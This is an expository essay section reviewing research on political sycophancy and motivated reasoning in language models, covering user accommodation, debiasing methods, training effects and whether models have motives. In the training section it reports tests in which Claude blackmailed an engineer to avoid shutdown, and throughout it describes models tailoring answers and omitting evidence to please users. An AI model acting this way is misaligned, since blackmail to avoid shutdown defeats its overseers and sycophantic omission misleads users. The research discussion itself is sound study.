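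The judges are a more general weakness of the experiment. They ranked the shifts less consistently when answers responded to both an identity and an opinion, and correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. On a sample of 100 of these answers, the correlation between the judges' average scores and people's was 0.63. That's good enough to detect a broad tendency to move left or right, but not to rank models precisely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader did better, matching the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 answers, but in all 24 of its errors it reported unwarranted agreement where the majority saw none.

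Fu and colleagues also asked the judges how each answer treated the evidence. When the model was given only the news item, 9% of answers left out one side's facts or arguments. This rose to 20% when it was also given the user's group, 28% with the user's opinion and 39% with both. Leaning towards the user isn't always sycophancy, because a policy dilemma may have no correct answer. Leaving out one side's evidence is harder to defend, and users are unlikely to notice the omission.

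### Loyalty and accommodation

A person with a group motive defends her own group, whereas the models in these experiments mostly adapted their answers to suit the user. The same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions for different users. If a Republican and a Democrat both ask about a new study of handgun bans, each may come away with a reason to think the other is wrong. A loyal Republican answering them would give both the same answer, or would at least find it harder to tell the Democrat what he wanted to hear.

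In an earlier study, Myra Cheng and colleagues presented 11 models with both sides of moral conflicts. The models endorsed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). A model that does this either has no settled view of who was right or doesn't express it.

Accommodation may even explain part of the left-wing slant that models show when they have no information about the user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, models moved eight times as far to the right for a conservative Republican as to the left for a progressive Democrat, possibly because they were already answering as if to a progressive. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, models chose the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time with no information about the user, 87% of the time for a progressive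 and 19% of the time for a conservative.

This is suggestive, but a model's report about what a user wants may not show what produced its answer. A simpler explanation for the difference between left and right is that models that already give Democrats' answers to most questions have little room to move further left, whether those answers come from accommodating users or from a slant in their training.

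The word "sycophancy" can make accommodation sound like a motive. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that it normally means flattering someone to gain favour. The studies they reviewed mostly measured whether answers changed, and none measured whether people experienced the answers as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", when researchers have measured only the answers.

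To separate loyalty from accommodation, a researcher can give the model a political identity and then vary the user's. A model loyal to its assigned side should move readily towards users who share its politics and resist those who don't. Fu and colleagues tested this with five of their models, which played a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character while answering users from the same three groups. The assigned character accounted for between 11% and 25% of the variation in the models' positions. But the character and the user had largely separate effects, and no combination of character, user identity and opinion explained more than 4.2% of the variation beyond what each explained alone. A model playing a conservative started further to the right, but a progressive user could still move it to the left.

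## Can the bias be removed, or does training put it back?

The easiest way to stop a model siding with its user is to tell it not to. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this with 60 invented disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model received both people's full accounts and picked a side in one word. The researchers changed only which account the prompt labelled as the user's own and which came first.

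Moving the user's label from one account to the other shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with an account by 9.34 on average, and Qwen's by 16.10. A shift of 9.34 multiplies the odds by about 11,000. The one-word format probably exaggerates the bias, since a model can't reply that both people have a point, but this way of deciding cases would still be unacceptable in a judge.

### Asking a model to be fair

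Christian and Mazor tried telling the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore which person was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 with every instruction. GPT-4.1's shift fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 with most of them, but fell to −5.94 when the model was told not to be sycophantic, which means it favoured whoever wasn't the user.

A second experiment shows why it's hard to correct a bias on request. The models made 65 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each prompt gave the person's race and gender, except for one version that left them out to show what the model would decide without that information. The table shows how far, in log-odds, the other answers were on average from the answer to that version.

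| Instruction | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions narrowed the gaps between groups, but each moved the answers further from those the model gave when it didn't know the person's group. Similarly, a bank manager who approved every loan would treat all groups equally, but he wouldn't be deciding as he would have without knowing the applicants' race. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 normally favoured male applicants slightly. When asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured female applicants by a wider margin.

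A prompt can also ask for accuracy, which is roughly what researchers do when they pay people for correct answers. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) tried this on agents that prefer the company of those who agree with them, a tendency psychologists call *belief congruence*. They first recreated a 1966 experiment by Milton Rokeach and Louis Mezei, in which a participant talks to four people, two of his own race and two of another. One person of each race agrees with him. He then picks two of the four to have coffee or work with.

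Someone choosing two of four people at random would pick the two who agree with him about 17% of the time, since there are six possible pairs. People picked that pair 20% to 40% of the time on a university campus, and about 60% of the time when applying for jobs at psychiatric hospitals. Averaged over all the settings, GPT-3.5 agents picked it 93% of the time, Qwen 2.5 agents 67% and Llama 3 agents 66%. The preference remained when Borah and colleagues replaced race with age, gender or arbitrary groups. Agents playing Democrats and Republicans also gave more weight to party than to race.

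Choosing like-minded company isn't a mistake in itself, and the agents had little else to go on, so the researchers looked for consequences. In one task, four agents, all playing Democrats or all playing Republicans, judged whether political claims were true, argued about them and judged them again. All three models were less accurate after the discussion.

The other task adapts a 2019 experiment on people by Joseph Marks, Tali Sharot and others. Agents learned how often four sources shared their politics and how often each was right about a meaningless pattern in some sentences. They then answered questions about the pattern and chose a source to consult. When the choice was between a political ally who was right half the time and an opponent who was right 80% of the time, the agents mostly chose the ally, as people had tended to do in the original experiment.

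Borah and colleagues tried two prompts as remedies. In one, an *accuracy nudge*, they asked agents to check their information. In the other, "global political citizenship", they gave agents the survey answers of a tolerant person, such as someone who can empathise with people from other parties. The figures for political claims are averages of the Democratic and Republican groups.

| | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
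|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims judged correctly after discussion** | | | |
| No remedy | 60.0% | 41.1% | 39.5% |
| Accuracy nudge | 64.8% | 47.6% | 49.0% |
| Citizenship prompt | 67.0% | 56.6% | 52.1% |
| **Chose the ally over the better source** | | | |
| No remedy | 71.8% | 88.6% | 82.8% |
| Accuracy nudge | 66.5% | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| Citizenship prompt | 67.9% | 91.2% | 95.3% |

Both prompts helped agents judge the claims. Borah and colleagues report an improvement of up to 37%, which for Llama 3 means about 15 percentage points. But random guessing would score 50%, so the prompts mostly raised two weak models to about that level. The score also mixes agents' ability to tell true claims from false ones with their readiness to accept claims in general. If most of the claims were false, agents could have improved just by rejecting more claims.

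The citizenship prompt worked best on political claims, but it made Llama 3 and Qwen more likely to consult an ally who knew nothing. Prompts are very easy to write, but a developer who relied on this one would need to retest it on every new task.

### Changing what the model sees

Borah and colleagues also put Democratic and Republican agents in the same discussion, based on the idea from psychology that contact between groups reduces prejudice. Mixed groups of GPT-3.5 agents judged 67.4% of the claims correctly, compared with 54.4% for Llama 3 and 49.3% for Qwen. That is about as good as the citizenship prompt. But a group can reach better answers just because its members' biases point in opposite directions, so this doesn't show that any agent became less partisan.

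A more thorough approach is to hide the information that causes the bias. People can't forget an applicant's race once they know it, but a model can send the question to a fresh copy of itself with the race left out. Christian and Mazor gave their models a tool for doing this. In the decisions about race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it only 35% of the time when asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race or gender, and never when told not to discriminate. In the disputes, both models rarely used the tool, and when they did, they often left out information that the copy needed.

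The researchers then hid the identities themselves. They relabelled the two people in each dispute with random letters, such as Person D and Person Q, asked a copy of the model for a verdict, and showed that verdict to the original model. The same procedure left no significant bias for or against any group in the decisions about race and gender. In the disputes, it reduced the bias towards the user much more than any instruction had, but some remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

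Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had an unbiased verdict and overruled it. The evidence doesn't establish this, since a model could have combined its own biased first reading with the copy's verdict. Similarly, a doctor who already suspects appendicitis will accept a second opinion more readily if it confirms appendicitis, without favouring anyone on purpose.

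In either case, a developer can avoid the problem by using the copy's decision. The label then can't affect the decision unless something else in the text reveals it. This requires an extra run of the model and makes the user wait longer.

Blinding works better for some political biases than for others. It's easy to remove an author's name from an argument, and the four models in the University of Zurich's study mostly agreed when the prompt named no author. Blinding is harder when the bias comes from the conclusion itself. A developer could relabel Kahan's gun-ban table as data on an unnamed treatment, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject. But a model asked whether a surprising new study is sound should take earlier research into account, and hiding that the study is about guns would prevent it from considering, say, forty earlier studies that found the opposite.

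### Changing the examples

Instructions and blinding don't change the underlying network. Changing the training text can stop a bias from forming, as Hu and colleagues showed when they removed the hostile and self-flattering sentences from partisan tweets. But removal only works when developers know which sentences to remove, and often they also have to decide what to add.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of added text. They tested Claude in fictional situations unrelated to politics, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. But their question, whether a correction works in situations that the training didn't cover, matters for any bias.

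Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. More examples of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers then trained a model on examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Using one twenty-eighth as much text, this worked about as well in the tests as training on the largest set of test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. Training on test-like examples had improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour in that kind of assessment.

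Training on text other than conversations can help too. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how Claude should behave and why. In one experiment, extra training on documents about this constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

If political bias works the same way, thousands of evenly worded answers about guns and abortion might reduce it less than fewer examples that explain why a study deserves the same scrutiny whichever party it helps. This is a guess, because resisting blackmail and reading a study fairly may have little in common.

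Claude drafted the advice used in the examples, then rewrote it to fit the constitution. Without that last step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The choice of rewriting model matters because, as Liu and colleagues found, a slanted model can pass on its slant even through text that contains no political opinions.

### Rewarding balance

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed what training rewards, aiming to make a model treat matching requests from the left and right the same way. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it produced a long list of harms, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and extremist movements.

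In their test, a model argues for and against each topic in 50 pairs, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. A language model judge then compares the two answers in a pair for differences in framing, such as extra caveats on one side, and this gives a score for *sentiment consistency*. A separate score, *helpfulness consistency*, is the average helpfulness of all the answers.

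To train Qwen3-14B, Phan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. They then rewarded Qwen for answers that fell midway between the two and were also useful:

*reward = closeness to the midpoint × helpfulness*

On other prompts they rewarded helpfulness alone, and they used only about 500 prompts of each kind. The table includes a separate test of even-handedness that uses differently worded requests Qwen hadn't seen in training.

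| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Even-handedness | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

These are large gains for so little training. The researchers used Gemini as the judge in training but GPT-5.5 for the consistency scores, so Qwen can't have improved those scores just by learning to write what Gemini rates highly. They also tried a prompt that Anthropic published to make Claude more even-handed. It improved the framing but reduced helpfulness by about as much.

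However, the name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading. A model that always helped the left and never helped the right would score 50%, the same as one that gave everyone half an answer. Qwen's starting score of 51.6% therefore doesn't show which side it favoured, if either, although a model that scores 95.1% can't favour either side by much.

A deeper problem is that treating both sides alike can mean two different things. Suppose there are ten independent studies of whether a gun ban reduces crime, and each result is three times as likely if its conclusion is true as if it's false. Eight find that the ban works and two find that it doesn't. Someone who starts with even odds should end with

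*odds that the ban works = 3⁸ ÷ 3² = 729 to 1*

If eight studies had found that the ban failed, the odds should be 729 to 1 the other way. A reader who reaches both answers treats the two sides alike, because she gives every study the same weight whichever side it helps. So does a reader who says "the evidence is mixed" in both cases, but she in effect ignores six of the eight studies on the stronger side.

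Rewarding a model for answering midway between a left-wing and a right-wing answer encourages the second kind of equality. Phan and colleagues accept that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus position, and suggest that developers could aim for the views of a citizens' assembly instead. But citizens can also be wrong about the evidence, and none of the scores in the table measures whether a model's claims are true.

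The danger is greatest for factual questions. Much of what Phan and colleagues measure is simpler, such as whether a model will write a persuasive essay for one side but refuse to for the other. Correcting that needn't make the model less accurate.

### When training puts a bias back

Later training can also undo a correction. Suppose a developer reduces the rate at which a model agrees with false claims from 30% to 10%, then trains it on the choices of raters who prefer agreement by 60 to 40. At a training strength of 4, the formula from Shapira and colleagues gives a new rate of 36%, which is higher than the original 30%.

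Kutasov and colleagues have more encouraging results. The benefits of their constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the correction. Training that rewards agreement would be a harder test.

Training can also add biases that nobody intended. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) counted a model as biased if it gave the same answer at least 20 times out of 30 to a request such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". OLMo 3 did this on 17.8% of prompts after pretraining, 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after training on tasks with checkable results. These biases weren't social or political, so they aren't evidence about partisanship. But most of them disappeared when the researchers put the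 same question in a different everyday setting, so a test with a single wording can easily mistake a quirk of the prompt for a settled preference.

A model can stop showing a bias on a test but still show it elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate there fell almost to zero. In situations very different from the training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Political fairness can also depend on context. In Chen's games, GPT-6 Astra split points evenly by default but favoured its own group after reading a polarised history.

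In other cases, training replaces one bias with another. Phan and colleagues argue that rewarding only balanced framing would have taught Qwen to hedge and refuse, which looks neutral but helps no one. They also argue that rewarding only helpfulness would have taught it to argue uncritically for whatever the prompt asked.

The best sign that training has removed a bias is improvement on tests that look different from the training. Qwen improved on one such test after training only on political writing tasks. Before the training, its choices between outcomes affecting different groups implicitly valued some groups' lives more than others'. Afterwards, its valuations were closer to equal across race, religion, political orientation and a set of public figures. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated work by OpenAI that rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness. One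 open model improved even in areas that the training had left out, but the method had much weaker effects on two other models.

Phan and colleagues tested Qwen on single requests that included no information about the user. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, models moved towards the politics of the user's group once that group was identified. An evenly trained model might still do the same if a user had mentioned voting Republican earlier in the conversation.

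## Can reasoning be motivated if the reasoner has no motive?

Suppose someone tells a model that she votes Republican, then asks about a new study that supports a handgun ban. The model calls the study weak, but when a Democrat asks, it calls the same study strong. If a person did this, we'd assume he wanted to please whoever he was talking to. When a model does it, there are at least four possible explanations.

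The model may be repeating an *association*. In human writing, criticism of such studies often follows signs that the writer is a Republican, and the network has learned to continue text accordingly. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, give roughly this explanation for why GPT-4o rates Vladimir Putin more highly after writing an essay that praises him. They point out that everything in a conversation can influence what a model writes next, and that trivial changes of wording or layout can greatly change its answers. Nobody explains those changes by saying that the model has a self, so we'd need a special reason to do so here. But this explanation is always available, because any effect in a model can be traced to the text in front of it. Any human action can likewise be traced to nerve cells, and that doesn't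 show that the person had no reason for it.

The model may instead be playing a character who has the motive. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that thinking of models this way lets us use words like "wants" and "believes" without taking them literally. They imagine a game of twenty questions in which the model has to think of an object. A person would choose one and stick to it, but the model only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the model may name a different object each time the reply is regenerated. They think a model is no more committed to its character than to the object, and that nothing behind the performance has an agenda of its own.

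This explains why the model's behaviour is consistent, since a friendly companion who puts a Republican at ease will do so in many different ways. But Shanahan and colleagues write about models that have only been pretrained, and they accept that post-training may start to break down the distinction between the character and the network that plays it. They also acknowledge that a model with private notes could write down an object and stick to it, and many current models do write such notes before they answer.

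Or training may have left the model with a disposition that works like a motive. If answers that suited the user scored well thousands of times, the network may now tend towards such answers even in new situations. That is much of what we mean by saying that somebody likes to be liked. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), who reported the Putin effect in *Kernels of Selfhood*, come close to this view. They credit GPT-4o with the beginnings of a human-like drive towards consistency, though they think it is most likely a kind of mimicry and don't suggest that the model is conscious.

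An argument about people gives this view some support. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach criticize psychologists for treating motives as causes of behaviour without explaining what motives are or how they work, and recommend studying the underlying mental computations. If a human motive is a certain pattern of computation, a network could in principle have the same pattern. A reply, *Motivation needs cognition but is not just about cognition* (2025), objects that rewards are only rewarding because people want and like them. This is a serious problem for the comparison with models, because a "reward" in training is a number that software uses to adjust the network, whether or not the network wants anything.

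Finally, the model may have a *motive in the full sense*, and want the user's approval or her party's success. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff don't argue for this, but they dispute a common reason for dismissing it. In their view, calling a model "just" a next-word predictor settles nothing unless the critic specifies which essential capacity it lacks and gives evidence for that. A supporter could also appeal to functionalism, the philosophical view that anything that functions as a wish is a wish, whether it occurs in a brain or elsewhere.

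A wish can lead a person to act in many different ways. A woman who wants her party to win will vote, argue and give money, and if one way of helping stops working, she'll look for another. The models in Fu and colleagues' experiments moved left for one user and right for the next, so they can't have had much loyalty to a party. A wish to please the user would fit those results better, but so would a trained habit of agreeing.

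### Past reward and expected reward

Kahan's accountant doubted the climate science without meaning to please her friends. *Socially adaptive belief* would explain her doubt as a response to unconscious expectations of how they would react. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, the philosopher Joshi explains why someone like her would come to share her friends' beliefs rather than just profess them. People are quite good at spotting insincerity, saying one thing while thinking another is uncomfortable, and someone who pretends has to keep track of who is listening.

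So we can't rule out motivated reasoning in a model merely because it has no conscious aim. But even though rewards shaped both the accountant's reasoning and the model's, hers could be motivated and the model's not. Her reasoning depends on what she expects to happen if she changes her mind, while training could produce the same answers in a model without giving it any expectations.

Two waiters learn to flatter customers because it earns them tips. When the owner announces that all tips will go to charity, one waiter stops flattering people that evening, while the other carries on for months out of habit. Past tips explain how both waiters learned to flatter, but only the one who stopped was still doing it for the money.

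Evolution offers a more extreme case. McKay and Dennett argue in *The Evolution of Misbelief* that people have some flattering illusions about themselves because such illusions were adaptive. A man might overrate his charm because doing so helped his ancestors have more children, even if he isn't trying to have more himself.

A finished model looks more like the waiter who carries on, because it gets no reward for any answer. But training might have taught the network to estimate how much approval each possible answer would get and give the one with the highest estimate. It would then be acting on an expectation of approval, even though none ever comes. The accountant could likewise go on dreading her old friends' disapproval long after they had forgotten her. Reward in training could therefore produce a model that reasons as she does, but doesn't guarantee it.

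To find out, researchers could do what the restaurant owner did and change what is rewarded, without giving the model any practice under the new terms. Suppose they reward a model for siding with the user's party until it does so 80% of the time. They then train it to predict ordinary documents, with no rewards attached. The documents describe two panels of graders that will score the model's answers from now on. The Cedar panel rewards siding with the user, and the Birch panel rewards accuracy. The documents also describe a Maple panel, which rewards accuracy but scores only another company's model. Each test prompt names one panel without restating what it rewards. These invented figures show how often the model might side with the user's party.

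| What drives the answers | Cedar | Birch | Maple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit left by past reward | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The reward expected now | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Any reminder of accuracy | 80% | 30% | 30% |

The researchers put the information in documents because a model might treat a statement in the prompt as an instruction. They include the Maple panel because any reminder of accuracy might make a model more careful, regardless of who is being scored.

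Even a model that changed its answers only for the Birch panel might be playing a character who cares about graders. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the role-play has real effects. The difference may still matter to a developer, because a new prompt can change a role, while a disposition left by training should show up across many roles.

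### Motivation to reason

It is also unclear what the motive does in people, even in Kahan's gun-ban experiment. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) reconstructed his explanation of why numerate people were more partisan. In their reconstruction, people check a table when it seems to threaten their side and otherwise accept their first impression.

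Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that the people who check the table calculate exactly as they would for the skin cream, and get the right answer. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as adjusting the weight of evidence to suit one's group, but these people give the evidence the weight it deserves. The people who don't check use an ordinary shortcut and do no further reasoning that a motive could distort. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that Kahan's explanation doesn't involve motivated reasoning, although it does involve motivation to reason.

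They also find a gap in the explanation. Numerate people often do the arithmetic for the skin cream, where nothing threatens them, so the absence of a threat can't explain why they skip it when a gun-control table seems to support their side. The philosopher Neil Levy suggests that more capable people recognise how threatening the right answer is and hold back their careful thinking. But they would have to do the calculation to discover that the answer is threatening. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre speculate that people may avoid checking political results for fear of what they'll find, and that fear would be a motive for not reasoning.

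How much this matters depends partly on how motivated reasoning is defined. If it includes any handling of evidence influenced by a wish for a particular conclusion, then someone who checks only the results she dislikes is a motivated reasoner, even if every check is accurate. But the distinction has practical consequences. Someone who checks selectively may only need a reason to check everything, and Rathje and colleagues' participants did accept more true stories from the other side when they were paid to be accurate. Checking everything might not help someone who distorts the evidence as she weighs it.

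Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that as long as Kahan's explanation might be correct, the numeracy effect adds no support for identity-protective cognition, even if researchers could reliably reproduce the effect. They don't claim that his explanation is correct, or that people never distort evidence to suit their group.

Comparing models with people is therefore misleading if it assumes that human partisans have a known motive that models lack. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that even trusting one's own side more may be a shortcut people use when seeking the truth.

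Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, designed an experiment to help separate rational from motivated learning. The order of information makes no difference to someone who follows Bayes' theorem. If she starts at even odds on a proposal, then reads an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 and learns of an endorsement with a ratio of 2, she ends at 6 to 1 whichever comes first. But if an endorsement from the other party makes people want to resist an argument, it should change how they read the argument only when they learn of the endorsement first. Little and Nunnari therefore vary when participants learn who has endorsed a real ballot proposition. Researchers could give models the same test, but they would also need a version without politics, because a model may give more weight to whatever comes first or last.

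### The Putin essays

Psychologists have long inferred a hidden motive from the way people's attitudes change. When someone agrees to write an essay against her own opinion, her opinion often moves towards the position she argued for. According to the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, she is uncomfortable about having argued for something she doesn't believe, and relieves the discomfort by believing it a little more. The effect is stronger when she thinks she chose to write the essay, and sometimes appears only then, because otherwise she can blame whoever told her to write it.

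Lehr and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this effect. In their first study, it wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. After each essay, they asked it four questions about Putin and told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. Its ratings moved strongly towards the position it had just argued.

The second study had 900 conversations. In half of them, Lehr and colleagues let the model choose freely which kind of essay to write, but told it that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they assigned an essay. They predicted that having a choice would make no difference, because a machine presumably has no sense of having chosen anything. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations, where 0 is the average across all the conversations.

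| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Offering GPT-4o a choice widened the gap by about a third. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and differences in quality didn't explain the result. They conclude that GPT-4o has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self".

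But a gap three-quarters as large appeared when the model had no choice, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift may be the effect of earlier text on later text, and Cummins and colleagues provide good evidence for that. They repeated the first study three times, varying who wrote the essay. The ratings moved towards the essay even when the user had supplied it, so the basic shift can occur when the model has no action of its own to justify.

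This leaves the effect of choice unexplained, because Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the second study. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they offer new data that they believe invalidate the criticism.

The effect of choice may still come from GPT-4o imitating human writing, in which people often defend what they chose. The two prompts also differed in more than choice, since one explained what the researchers needed and the other gave an order. A better experiment would vary both who wrote the essay and whether that author had a choice. If GPT-4o's ratings moved further towards the position of a freely written essay than an ordered one, even when a stranger had written it, the effect couldn't depend on a need to justify its own conduct.

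*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) reports a different result from another simulation, which put characters run by a language model through three classic experiments, including one about a boring task. The researchers built some characters around psychological theories of attitude change. A minimal character without these theories didn't change its attitude in any condition. Language models therefore don't always show an effect like GPT-4o's in dissonance experiments, and whether they do can depend on how researchers set up the character.

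Self-perception theory offers another explanation for the shift in people, one that doesn't involve discomfort. It holds that people work out what they think partly by observing what they do, so a woman who has just praised Putin concludes that she must quite like him. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, this theory began as a rival to dissonance theory, but psychologists later accepted that self-perception better explains people whose attitudes are vague, while dissonance better explains people who have clearly acted against their beliefs. Self-perception is easier to imagine in a model because it needs no distress. Lehr and colleagues argue that it would still require some kind of self to observe, but a model could draw the same conclusion about a stranger from the stranger's essay.

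Researchers have also begun to look for signs of conflict inside models. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested how far four models would change their views on 12 health claims when they met contrary evidence from sources of varying authority. The models differed considerably, but none was noticeably open to persuasion on clearly false claims. The study also measured uncertainty in the answer probabilities of two open models, and found that it was related to persuasion differently in each. But uncertainty isn't discomfort, so even a consistent relationship wouldn't show that a model has a motive.

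### What models can show about people

If researchers proved that a model had no motive and still favoured evidence that suited a group, they would have shown that a system can produce this pattern without having a motive, but not that people lack one. A player piano can reproduce a pianist's pauses without having feelings, and we can't infer from this whether the pianist had any when she recorded the roll.

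In terms of Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratio is about 1. If partisans write as they do out of loyalty, a network trained on their writing will probably learn the pattern. If they write as they do because they have learned different things, their writing may look much the same, and the network will probably learn the pattern from that too. If the chance is 90% either way, then

*odds that people have the motive = prior odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.9) = prior odds*

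Nor would a model's failure to show the pattern prove that a motive is necessary, since post-training may have suppressed a habit from pretraining.

Lehr and colleagues argue for a more limited conclusion, that language must be sufficient to pass the drive for consistency on to a model. They don't think language is necessary for having the drive, since studies have found similar effects in animals without language. Even the claim that language is sufficient may be too strong, because GPT-4o also had post-training, and some of the effect could come from people's ratings of its answers. Passing a habit on is also different from creating it, as with the accountant's newspaper column.

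We could learn more from a model trained on text that no partisan wrote. Researchers could use software to write thousands of accurate but one-sided reports about an invented dispute, train one copy of a network on each side's reports, and ask both copies to judge the same new study. If they disagreed about its quality as Ruth and Tom did, the result would show that differences in knowledge can produce the pattern without a group motive at any stage. It wouldn't show that such differences explain the whole pattern in people, because the members of Team Spain favoured their side without knowing any more about Spain than the others did.

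A model without a motive can also reproduce errors that other people's motives caused. Joshi argues that social pressure is most likely to distort a belief when being wrong does the believer almost no harm, other people care what she believes, and the evidence is too complex to check easily. Anyone who notices that her beliefs meet these conditions has a reason to be less confident in them. She has the same reason to be less confident in a model's answers on those subjects, because the people who wrote its training text were under that pressure, even though the model wasn't.
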